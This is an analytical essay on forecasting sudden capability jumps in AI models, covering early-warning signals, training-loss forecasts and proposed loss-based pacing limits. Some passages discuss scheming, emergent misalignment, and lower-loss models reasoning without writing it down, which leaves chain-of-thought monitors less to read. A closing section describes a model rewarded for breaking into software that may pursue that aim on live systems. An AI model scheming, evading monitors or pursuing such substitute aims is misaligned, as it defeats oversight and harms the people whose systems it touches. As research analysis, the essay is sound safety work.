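To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that had an ability with the one just before it. They recorded where each attention head in the later model attended while processing a prompt. Then they ran the earlier model on the same prompt, forcing 16 of its heads to attend to the same places and changing nothing else. This recovered most of the ability. The earlier model could apparently already use the right information, but its heads did not yet attend to it. The method explains a past jump well, but it can't predict when the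 next will happen because it needs attention patterns from the later checkpoint.

An experiment with an artificial task shows why the timing of a jump might be random. A small network had to solve 16 sparse parity puzzles at once, each of which depended on three of the same 16 input bits. It solved them in sudden steps, and the order and timing varied between training runs with different random seeds. When the researchers pushed every attention head towards the right input bits, the network learned the task almost immediately. They suspect that each head searches for useful patterns independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one.

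Suppose, as a simple model of such a search, that a network has a 2% chance of finding the pattern in every 1,000 steps. The average run takes 50,000 steps to find it, but one in ten succeeds within about 5,200 steps, and one in ten has still not succeeded after 114,000. About 6% have not succeeded by step 143,000, where Pythia's training ends. If a larger network has a 4% chance, the average time halves and the share that has not succeeded by step 143,000 drops to 0.3%. Because the chance of success stays constant in this model, a run that has gone 100,000 steps without success is no closer to it than one that has just started, and there is no precursor to find.

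The timing of jumps in real training is probably not entirely random, since Barak and colleagues found steady hidden progress on parity puzzles. The degree of randomness may well differ from one ability to another.

### Averages that describe no run

Luck also makes it hard to predict the model size at which a jump will appear. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. The split remained with a continuous score based on the highest loss on any token of the answer.

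In the following made-up example, successful runs score 80% and failed runs score 0%. The last column gives the chance that a company training one model of each size, from smallest to largest, sees its first success at that size.

| Relative model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Chance of first success here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| 4 | 60% | 48% | 38% |
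| 8 | 90% | 72% | 23% |

A forecaster who fits a curve to the averages would predict 48% for a model of size 4, but no such model scores anywhere near 48%. The company would see a sudden jump from 0% to 80%, most likely at size 4 but quite possibly at size 2 or 8. (In the remaining 2.5% of cases, it would see no success at all.)

The average can even fall while successful runs keep improving. This happened when Zhao and colleagues trained models to count and tested them on sequences longer than those in training. Over a certain range, making the models wider reduced the share of runs that succeeded.

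Some runs can succeed at model sizes well below those at which most runs do. On the addition task, the first successes appeared suddenly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, while typical runs still failed. Models may therefore be able to learn an ability at a much smaller size than the one at which a company first sees it.

Training loss doesn't necessarily show whether a run has made a jump. Zhao and colleagues took a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some runs then scored close to 0% on MMLU because they did not give answers in the required format, while others scored 25% or more. But the training losses of the 80 runs formed a single smooth cluster. The jump is modest, since a model can score 25% by guessing. The experiment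 also reset only part of a trained model.

Repeating small training runs with different seeds only slowly reduces the uncertainty about how often they succeed. If six out of ten succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Even knowing the exact rate would not be enough to predict what will happen in the single run of the company's largest model. So far, forecasting an individual run requires a known precursor.

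Developers might also be able to make the timing less random. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* describes a small trial in which models trained briefly on artificial patterns before they saw ordinary text. These models tended to learn earlier how to finish repeated words, but they showed no consistent gain on numbered lists. The result is tentative because the trial used only four seeds.

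### Warning signs without a date

Some warning signs might work even if nobody knows what the network is learning. The best-known example comes from ecology. A fish population usually recovers after a bad year, but it recovers more slowly as fishing increases, and beyond some threshold it collapses. Ecologists call the slower recovery near a threshold "critical slowing down". In principle it should appear in many kinds of systems, because the forces that restore the old state weaken near the threshold.

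In a simple model, a small disturbance shrinks as e^(−*rt*), where *t* is time and *r* is the recovery rate, which reaches zero at the threshold. Half the disturbance is gone after about eight months if *r* is 1 per year, and after about seven years if *r* is 0.1. Ecologists can rarely disturb a whole lake or fishery to measure *r*, so they look at natural fluctuations. When *r* falls from 1 to 0.1, the correlation between one year's level and the next rises from 0.37 to 0.90, and the variance grows tenfold if the random shocks stay the same size.

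These signs show that a threshold is near, but predicting the date of the collapse takes more information. Suppose the recovery rate has halved over five years. If the rate is proportional to the remaining distance from the threshold, half the distance is left, and at the same pace the population will collapse in another five years. But at a common type of tipping point, the rate is proportional to the square root of the distance. Then only a quarter of the distance is left, and the collapse is 20 months away. The pace can also change if people fish more or less, and one very bad season can push the population past the threshold early.

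Financial data show the same limitation. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of market crashes, found that variability rose before every known crash it examined, but also rose strongly seven times with no crash afterwards. It concludes that such signals do not forecast when a crash might occur.

The evidence for these signals also has a selection problem, since researchers often tested them on historical records of systems chosen because they had collapsed. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so nothing was pushing them towards a threshold. Some still died out after a chance series of deaths. Before the 266 collapses, variance and autocorrelation (the similarity between successive readings) tended to rise more than in the simulations as a whole.

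This happens because a population that collapses by chance has to move away from its usual level quickly, which makes the last readings unusual and similar to one another. Most populations in that position at the time of the warning would have recovered, so the collapse that followed does not make the warning a success. A later paper, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), found that the variance also rose during large chance swings that did not end in a collapse.

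Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show early warning signals but never have a critical transition. O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) state their conclusion about real lakes in their title, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

### The same idea in neural networks

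Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, look for similar signs in a network's losses. They choose a set of examples, called the probe set, and record the loss on each one at regular intervals. From a sliding window of recent records, they calculate a covariance matrix, which shows how strongly the losses rise and fall together. The matrix's eigenvalues give the strength of each separate pattern of movement. Two numbers summarise them:

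- The spectral heat capacity is the variance of the eigenvalues. It is high when one pattern dominates.
- The participation ratio is the square of their sum, divided by the sum of their squares. It roughly counts the patterns that are active.

Take four examples whose losses each have a variance of 1. If the losses move independently, the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 4. If the losses are perfectly correlated, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so the heat capacity is 3 and the participation ratio is 1.

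The method is based on the idea that a new ability affects many examples at once, so their losses should start to move together before any of them falls much. It takes little compute because it only requires running the model on the probe set.

Hennick and Corlouer prove that the heat capacity gives early warning of one class of transition, in which the network's current state gradually becomes less stable, as in critical slowing down. A blog post explaining the work, *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, points out that a system can also jump abruptly from one stable state to another while the first remains just as stable. The post argues that the heat capacity can still detect some of these jumps in neural networks, because the losses begin to move together when training finds a new direction, before the network has moved far along it.

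The method worked in simple linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads and emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour). According to the post, it needed almost no tuning. But the researchers already knew that a transition happened in each case, so Boettiger and Hastings's criticism applies here too. Howe notes that Hennick and Corlouer report neither lead times nor a false-alarm rate. A reader of the post asked whether one eigenvalue would also dominate when a model learns a skill gradually. If so, a rise in the heat capacity would show that the model is learning something, but not that a jump is near.

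Researchers could settle much of this by scoring the heat capacity the way Howe scored the previous-token head, and by adding runs in which the model learns gradually. If the delay between the rise in heat capacity and the jump were regular, they could use the rise to predict when the jump would come. Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeated experiments for the same reason, and these are much easier with small neural networks than with lakes.

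### Abilities that exist before anyone sees them

An ability can form in a model before anyone sees it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) distinguished these two moments in small image generators. They trained the models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, each labelled with numbers for its colour and size. They then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data.

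With ordinary descriptions, some of the five runs produced small blue circles reliably after about 8,000 steps, while others never did. Two other methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000. One exaggerated the colour in the description, for example by making a bluish value bluer. The other added the component for "blue" or "small" directly to the model's internal activity.

Neither method worked much before then, which is good evidence that the methods revealed an ability rather than supplying it. Park and colleagues also took the part of the finished model that processes descriptions and put it into earlier checkpoints. In cases where the finished model could respond to ordinary descriptions, these modified checkpoints also began to work at around step 6,000. The model later learned mainly to connect ordinary descriptions to an ability it already had.

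The hidden ability formed at nearly the same step in every run, even though the step at which it became visible varied widely. Some of the apparent luck in other experiments might therefore affect when an ability becomes visible rather than when it forms. The patching experiment on Pythia doesn't settle this, because the researchers had to import attention patterns from a later checkpoint, whereas the exaggerated colours required nothing from a later model.

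A model can gain a capability long before ordinary prompts reveal it. Park and colleagues asked a model trained on photographs of celebrities for women wearing hats, a combination missing from its training data. Ordinary prompts still failed after 2 million training steps, but direct changes to the model's internal activity began to produce such pictures at around step 500,000. This test used a simple combination of two features, and Park and colleagues call for more work on realistic data. They suggest that generative models in general may have capabilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal, and cite language models that did poorly on BIG-Bench tasks until researchers asked them to reason step by step.

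The date when a jump becomes visible may depend on what people invent after training has finished. Better prompts and new tools can both reveal an ability. A model that often guesses where a software flaw is, but can't tell its good guesses from its bad ones, may suddenly become useful when it can run the program and check. Post-training can make a model use an ability that it rarely showed before, but it can also teach new skills, so a sharp improvement afterward doesn't prove that the model already had the ability.

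The invented company could reduce this uncertainty by testing every checkpoint with its best prompts, its best tools and a little fine-tuning. It should also keep old checkpoints and retest them whenever it finds a better method. Suppose it improves its tools in August and finds that the April model, which had seemed unable to find any flaws, can now find 40% of them. The ability had formed by April, and the jump in July was partly a change in how the model responded to the old test. If the company had waited until July to lock down its servers, it would have been at least three months late. Such tests can show only the latest date an ability could have formed, because a failure may just mean that nobody has found the right method yet.

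### Not knowing what to watch

Howe's method needs a known precursor, which most abilities lack. General measurements do not fully solve this problem, because someone still has to choose where to apply them.

Sudden changes can be hard to predict even in simple ecological models. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, show that a system can collapse without the usual warning signals. This can happen when one quantity in the system recovers quickly from disturbances while another recovers more and more slowly. Someone who measures only the first sees nothing unusual, and even measuring the second may not help if natural disturbances rarely affect it. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that correct prediction requires detailed knowledge of the approaching change, which people often gain only after the collapse.

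Choosing a probe set raises the same difficulty for Hennick and Corlouer's method. If none of the examples depends on the new ability, their losses won't move together when it forms. The blog post acknowledges this but says a small random sample works in the usual experiments because their data are simple. One reader asked how anyone could choose examples that cover every skill involved in scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers don't share. The post gives no general answer, but expresses the hope of borrowing ideas from quantum chemistry, where a poor choice of mathematical building blocks can make a calculation miss the breaking of a chemical bond.

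A general measurement may also change too late. In the task with 16 parity puzzles, two attention heads suddenly narrowed their attention when the network solved one of the puzzles. Researchers could track this in every head without knowing the task. But the narrowing came in the same short window of training as the fall in loss, so it would have given little or no warning.

The most promising remedy is to compare the checkpoints from before and after each jump and look for the parts of the model that changed. Researchers can then check when those parts began to form and whether they can be used to predict jumps in new runs. But the parts may differ even between prompts. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia models, researchers listed the 16 most important attention heads for each of two copying prompts. The two lists shared only six heads on average, though this was still several times more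 than chance would produce.

If no model has an ability yet, researchers have no jump in that ability to study. A company that wants to predict when a model will be able to find software flaws, for example, can still build a probe set from the skills this seems to require, such as following data through a program or predicting what an unusual input will do. If the losses on these examples start to move together, the company would have reason to test more often, but not yet enough evidence to predict the month of the jump.

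## Forecasting the next jump in frontier models from training loss

A company that doesn't know which internal signs to watch can still track its model's training loss, which changes at least slightly with almost everything the model learns. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and used them to forecast the next jump. He expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, which could happen within months if recent progress continues. He also proposes that AI companies agree to stop at certain losses until they can monitor their models better.

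### Which abilities came at which loss

Pachocki gives each base model's loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's source code that was excluded from the training data. The table lists the abilities he links to each loss level, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German account of his post. The typical probability is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens.

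| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Large gains in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| Forecast | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Not named |

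Pachocki writes that soon after OpenAI switched to the model at 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks a similar burst of advances could come in pretraining research as early as 2027. He doesn't know which abilities to expect between 0.68 and 0.70, and suspects that nobody may be testing for them yet.

Pachocki's forecast is hard to score because it names no ability. Almost any impressive result from a model with a loss of 0.69 could count as a success, and Pachocki gives no result that would count as a failure. Yudkowsky's objection, that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, also applies to the table, because Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the abilities had appeared. Du and colleagues also found loss thresholds in small models after the fact, by testing checkpoints on both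 sides of them. The earlier levels in the table are 0.08, 0.11 and 0.04 apart, and no obvious rule based on these gaps would put the next level at 0.68 to 0.70.

A more modest forecast has better support. It is reasonable to expect a model with a loss of 0.70 to be considerably more capable than one at 0.76, even if nobody can say at which tasks. Large improvements in loss have come with large improvements in ability, and loss has stayed usable for four years, whereas benchmarks become less useful as models approach perfect scores. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that loss measures prediction and not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate.

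### Turning the loss into a date

A forecaster needs to know how fast the loss is falling to estimate when OpenAI will reach the window. In an analysis published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, has a loss of 0.761. An unreleased model that OpenAI had in November has a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures. The next table shows the remaining distance divided by each rate.

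| From | To | At the old rate | At the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 0.70 | 2.7 years | 4.6 months |
| 0.76 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 0.68 | 3.6 years | 6.2 months |
| 0.73 (unreleased model) | 0.70 | 1.5 years | 2.5 months |
| 0.73 (unreleased model) | 0.68 | 2.4 years | 4 months |

If we count from Astra's release in mid-November, OpenAI would release a model at 0.70 in early April 2027 at the new rate, or in August 2029 at the old one. If we count from the unreleased model, OpenAI would have a model at 0.70 internally by early February 2027 at the new rate.

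The new rate is uncertain. Cotra and Denain left the unreleased model out of their fit, and at most six of the 13 models date from after the break. According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now estimates a speed-up of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. If the old rate stays at 0.022, the fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take between three and eight months.

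The old rate of 0.022 a year doesn't describe steady progress either. It averages one large step and a long plateau: GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08 in about a year, but GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4. If loss tends to fall in steps, extending a straight line from the latest step could give a badly wrong forecast for the next few months.

Pachocki's window may also be in the wrong place. If the estimated loss at which an ability appears is off by 0.01, the date moves by about three weeks at the new rate, or five and a half months at the old one. Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as a success if it was within 0.1 of the true threshold. They measured loss on different text, so the scales don't match exactly, but an error of 0.1 on OpenAI's scale would move the date by nearly eight months at the new rate, or four and a half years at the old one.

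### Why the loss began to fall faster

The date depends mostly on how long the new rate lasts, which depends on what caused it. One possible cause is that OpenAI's models now do much of the work of improving pretraining. If so, each new model could speed up work on the next, and progress may outpace even the steeper line.

The most detailed evidence for this explanation comes from Anthropic, which METR examined with unusual access. METR concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI-assisted research probably caused most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports this view approvingly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment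 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible readings.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance explains Anthropic's speed-up. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused that speed-up. Anthropic's came in late 2025 and was about the same size. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later. This is a good reason to be cautious about METR's conclusion, but it can't explain the break in OpenAI's loss, which is measured on the base model before reinforcement learning begins.

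Another explanation is delayed scaling. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its researchers had collected, and then used spare computing power for several larger runs in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would be enough time for this, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

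OpenAI's figures fit this account fairly well. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the later GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, an older and larger model. So some of the early fall in loss only recovered a level that OpenAI had already reached with GPT-4.5. GPT-6.2 is far below that level, though, so recovery can't account for the rest of the fall.

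The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility, and OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. GPT-4o also used a newer tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, than the one GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared, and it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this.

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose the −ln *p* values for a piece of code add up to 91 over 100 tokens, for a loss of 0.91. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 95 tokens and the model predicts the whole code equally well, the total is still 91, but the loss rises to 0.96. That increase would offset about two years of progress at the old rate. An uncorrected tokenizer change could therefore make progress before 2026 look slower than it was. It wouldn't produce the steep fall in loss after February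 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

OpenAI's sample is also a narrow test because it contains only the company's own code. Raschka expects some future gains to come from choices such as how much code to include in the training data. Adding more code would probably lower the loss on OpenAI's sample faster than the loss on other text.

The next few models should help to separate the explanations. If gw is right about a backlog, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its stored research and spare compute. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, the fall should continue or speed up. It would also help if OpenAI published how much compute each model took, as Raschka would like. A fall that came with much larger runs would favour delayed scaling, while a fall at constant compute would point to better methods, although it wouldn't show whether people or AI had found them.

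### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded with his company's training losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he has reservations about using it to set limits. 机器之心 gives the figures for individual models. The last column shows scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

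| Model | Date | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

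These losses are much lower than OpenAI's because Anthropic measures them on different data, so the two curves are comparable in shape but not in value. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. It attributes part of this difference to the years before, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

A rough calculation from the endpoints leaves the speed-up unclear. Loss fell from 0.313 for Anthropic's first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5 in September, it fell slightly more slowly, at about 0.017 a year. The rate doubles, to about 0.043 a year, only if the second period ends with the unreleased November model instead. Anthropic's figures therefore give some support for a general speed-up, but one far smaller than a factor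 of seven.

The unreleased models also show that outsiders get their information late. Anthropic had a model with a loss of 0.238 in August, but Opus 5.5, which it released in September, was still at 0.243. A forecaster who uses only released models would date each loss level too late. Even a one-month delay matters when OpenAI's whole fall from 0.76 to 0.70 might take less than five months.

### Large gains in ability with no change in loss

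If lower loss means greater ability, OpenAI's faster progress in loss should also show up in measures of ability, but neither the ECI nor METR's index, the MCI, has a break in early 2026. Two weeks earlier, METR's researchers had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that such capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

Three of them proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a research note that METR says has had less review than its reports. In Techkoll's summary of the hypothesis, models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length or check an answer. Better use of those tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. Both indexes let models write as much as is useful, so they measure a mixture of the two skills. If OpenAI's gains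 came mainly from longer reasoning before 2026 and mainly from pretraining afterwards, an index could rise steadily through the break.

Earlier measurements fit this idea. Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures of ability sped up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and OpenAI's loss was almost flat. The reasoning models made a one-off leap and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, showed no speed-up. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks of that kind. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, so it could have missed a change.

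Kaplan's first objection to loss limits is that loss does not reflect these gains at all. The table gives the figures 机器之心 reports for OpenAI's models, with index scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher because OpenAI gave it much more reinforcement learning. Those 22 points are about 45% of the gain from GPT-4o to Astra. Anthropic saw a smaller gain of the same kind from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which have equal losses.

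Training loss is still informative when models have similar post-training. For example, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored ten points higher. But loss failed to signal at least one major jump, the arrival of reasoning models.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, is not reflected in their loss. Among reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, he found that ECI scores still rose over time, 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was about the same whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture. He is unsure whether it holds for models like OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

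### Limits that need no date

Pachocki's proposal depends less on an exact forecast than his prediction does. Developers would agree on a limit, defined by training loss and other measurements, and commit not to pass it until they reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. One example he gives is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Once developers reached the milestone, the next limit would apply.

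A rule that stops training at a set loss can work even if nobody knows when the next jump will come or which ability it will involve. If the loss falls seven times faster than expected, the developer reaches the limit sooner and stops there. Developers can also anticipate reaching the limit, because they can predict the loss of a large run from smaller ones. They can measure the loss before reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks.

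Loss is also a better basis for a limit than the amount of computation in a training run, which several American laws use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than that, including some of the most capable. Training methods have improved so quickly that, in Kaplan's view, a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. A limit based on loss would account for these improvements, because a better method lowers the loss even if computation stays the same.

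Someone still has to choose the limit. If the dangerous ability appears at a loss of 0.73, a limit of 0.70 comes too late. Stopping every 0.02 to study the model thoroughly would reduce this risk, because a developer would never be more than 0.02 beyond the last model it had studied. It would reach a stop about every seven weeks at OpenAI's new rate, or about every eleven months at the old one.

Equal drops in loss may not bring equal gains in ability, because no model can predict text perfectly and nobody knows the lowest loss possible. Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the weaknesses of his measure. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.30, but 55% if it is 0.65. Close to the floor, a small drop in loss could bring a very large change in what the model can do.

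Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are less troubled by loss's weak connection to particular tasks and its unknown floor. These gaps make it hard to decide when to slow down, but the three researchers think that time has already come. They consider the proposal helpful but weaker than some alternatives. They also point out that Pachocki names nobody to judge whether a company has kept to a limit, and think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test set for all companies.

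### How companies could get round a limit

The simplest way to get around a loss limit is to make the loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, so is its average loss. The model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once. It would be harder to judge a company that trained its model to predict several tokens at a time or adopted an odd tokenizer, because the company might have honest reasons.

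Kaplan's second objection is that such distortions do a company almost no harm, because customers don't pay for low loss. For example, the company could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining and get a worse loss without a worse product after reinforcement learning. To get a worse score on an index of abilities, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, and auditors would be more likely to catch the lie.

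Kaplan's third concern is that a company could obey the limit and put its effort into reinforcement learning instead. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Companies might take smaller base models and do much more reinforcement learning on them, or even move some next-token prediction into the later stage, where the limit wouldn't count it. If Ivanov's estimate holds for the leading companies, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because his open models come from a period when developers were also free to improve pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find more ways around the limit.

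Kaplan argues that this shift could make models less safe as well as more capable. Heavy reinforcement learning can amplify any mistake in the rewards, and Anthropic has preliminary evidence that its larger base models behaved better after the same post-training. But draganover (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that models built on base models with lower loss can do more without writing their reasoning down, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI has found this pattern, but replies that the models used as monitors will improve too. The disagreement matters for Pachocki's plan because he wants to use the pause to improve monitoring, and a lower loss may weaken the monitoring that companies already have.

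A loss limit could also create the kind of sudden change it is supposed to prevent. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) repeats Anthropic's warning that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. When the limit rises, or one company breaks it, they could apply all these methods at once. If gw is right about OpenAI, roughly this happened in early 2026, when two years of stored research produced several large drops in loss within months. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on pretraining methods. Even without that restriction, they think a delay is worthwhile unless the later catching-up does more harm than the extra time does good.

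Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model. These include an index of abilities and tests of whether the model can evade monitoring. The company would also record how much AI speeds up its research and how much of the work people still do. Outside evaluators would test unreleased models, with access similar to what employees have. After training a new model, the company would wait some days before using it for AI research.

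This combination covers the main gap in Pachocki's proposal, because o3 would have triggered a limit based on the index. But it gives less warning, because a company can measure the index only after post-training, when it already has the capable model. Loss is therefore most useful for deciding when to stop and test, and much less reliable as the only safeguard.

The hypothetical company could adopt such a rule in January. It would lock down its servers before any checkpoint's loss fell below the lowest it had already studied, then pause training to run its full set of tests each time the loss fell another 0.02. It wouldn't need to predict whether the first pause would come in April or July. It would need a separate rule for post-training that required the same tests after every large round of reinforcement learning, even if the base model's loss hadn't changed.

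## Why a forecast of ability does not settle alignment

A capability forecast predicts a score on a set of tasks, and models with different aims can get the same score. Even if the invented company stopped training at the right loss and its forecaster named the right ability and month, they would still not know what the new model would do with that ability.

### Equal scores, different aims

Suppose the company trains its model on copies of programs in a sealed test environment and rewards it each time it proves a flaw by breaking in. The company wants a model that helps people fix flaws, but a model that aimed only to break into software would earn the same rewards, because breaking into a test copy serves both aims. The two aims would lead to different actions if the model found a flaw in a customer's live server. Alignment depends on what the model does in cases like this, where the intended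 aim and a substitute aim conflict.

If the aims conflict on a fraction *f* of the test tasks, two equally skilled models, one with each aim, can differ in score by at most *f*. With a conflict on 1% of the tasks, their scores are within one percentage point of each other. With no conflict at all, the scores are identical and carry no information about the aim. In terms of Bayes' rule, the odds on the intended aim after seeing a score are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

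P(score given the intended aim) / P(score given the substitute aim)

Here the ratio is 1, so a forecaster who thought in January that the intended aim was three times as likely as the substitute should still think so in July, whether the model finds 7% of the flaws or 70%. This doesn't hold if the forecaster has a separate reason to believe that more capable models tend to have better or worse aims. People who write about AI safety disagree about whether such a reason exists.

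The company could also forecast what the model will do on tasks where the aims conflict. But someone has to think of the substitute aim before anyone can write those tasks.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained model and used the same training examples, differing only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into an answer. On ordinary new sentence pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of the pairs.

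A copy can get many of these pairs right by assuming that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. This shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. McCoy and colleagues tested all the copies on pairs like this, where the shortcut gives the answer "follows" but the correct answer, based on grammar, is "doesn't follow". Guessing would score 50%.

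| First sentence | Sentence that does not follow | Worst copy | Average | Best copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists | The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0% | 1% | 4% |

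A score far below 50% means a copy was following the shortcut rather than guessing. On pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, every copy scored between 93% and 98%. It was therefore almost impossible to tell from the ordinary test which copy would get every swapped sentence wrong and which would get two thirds of them right.

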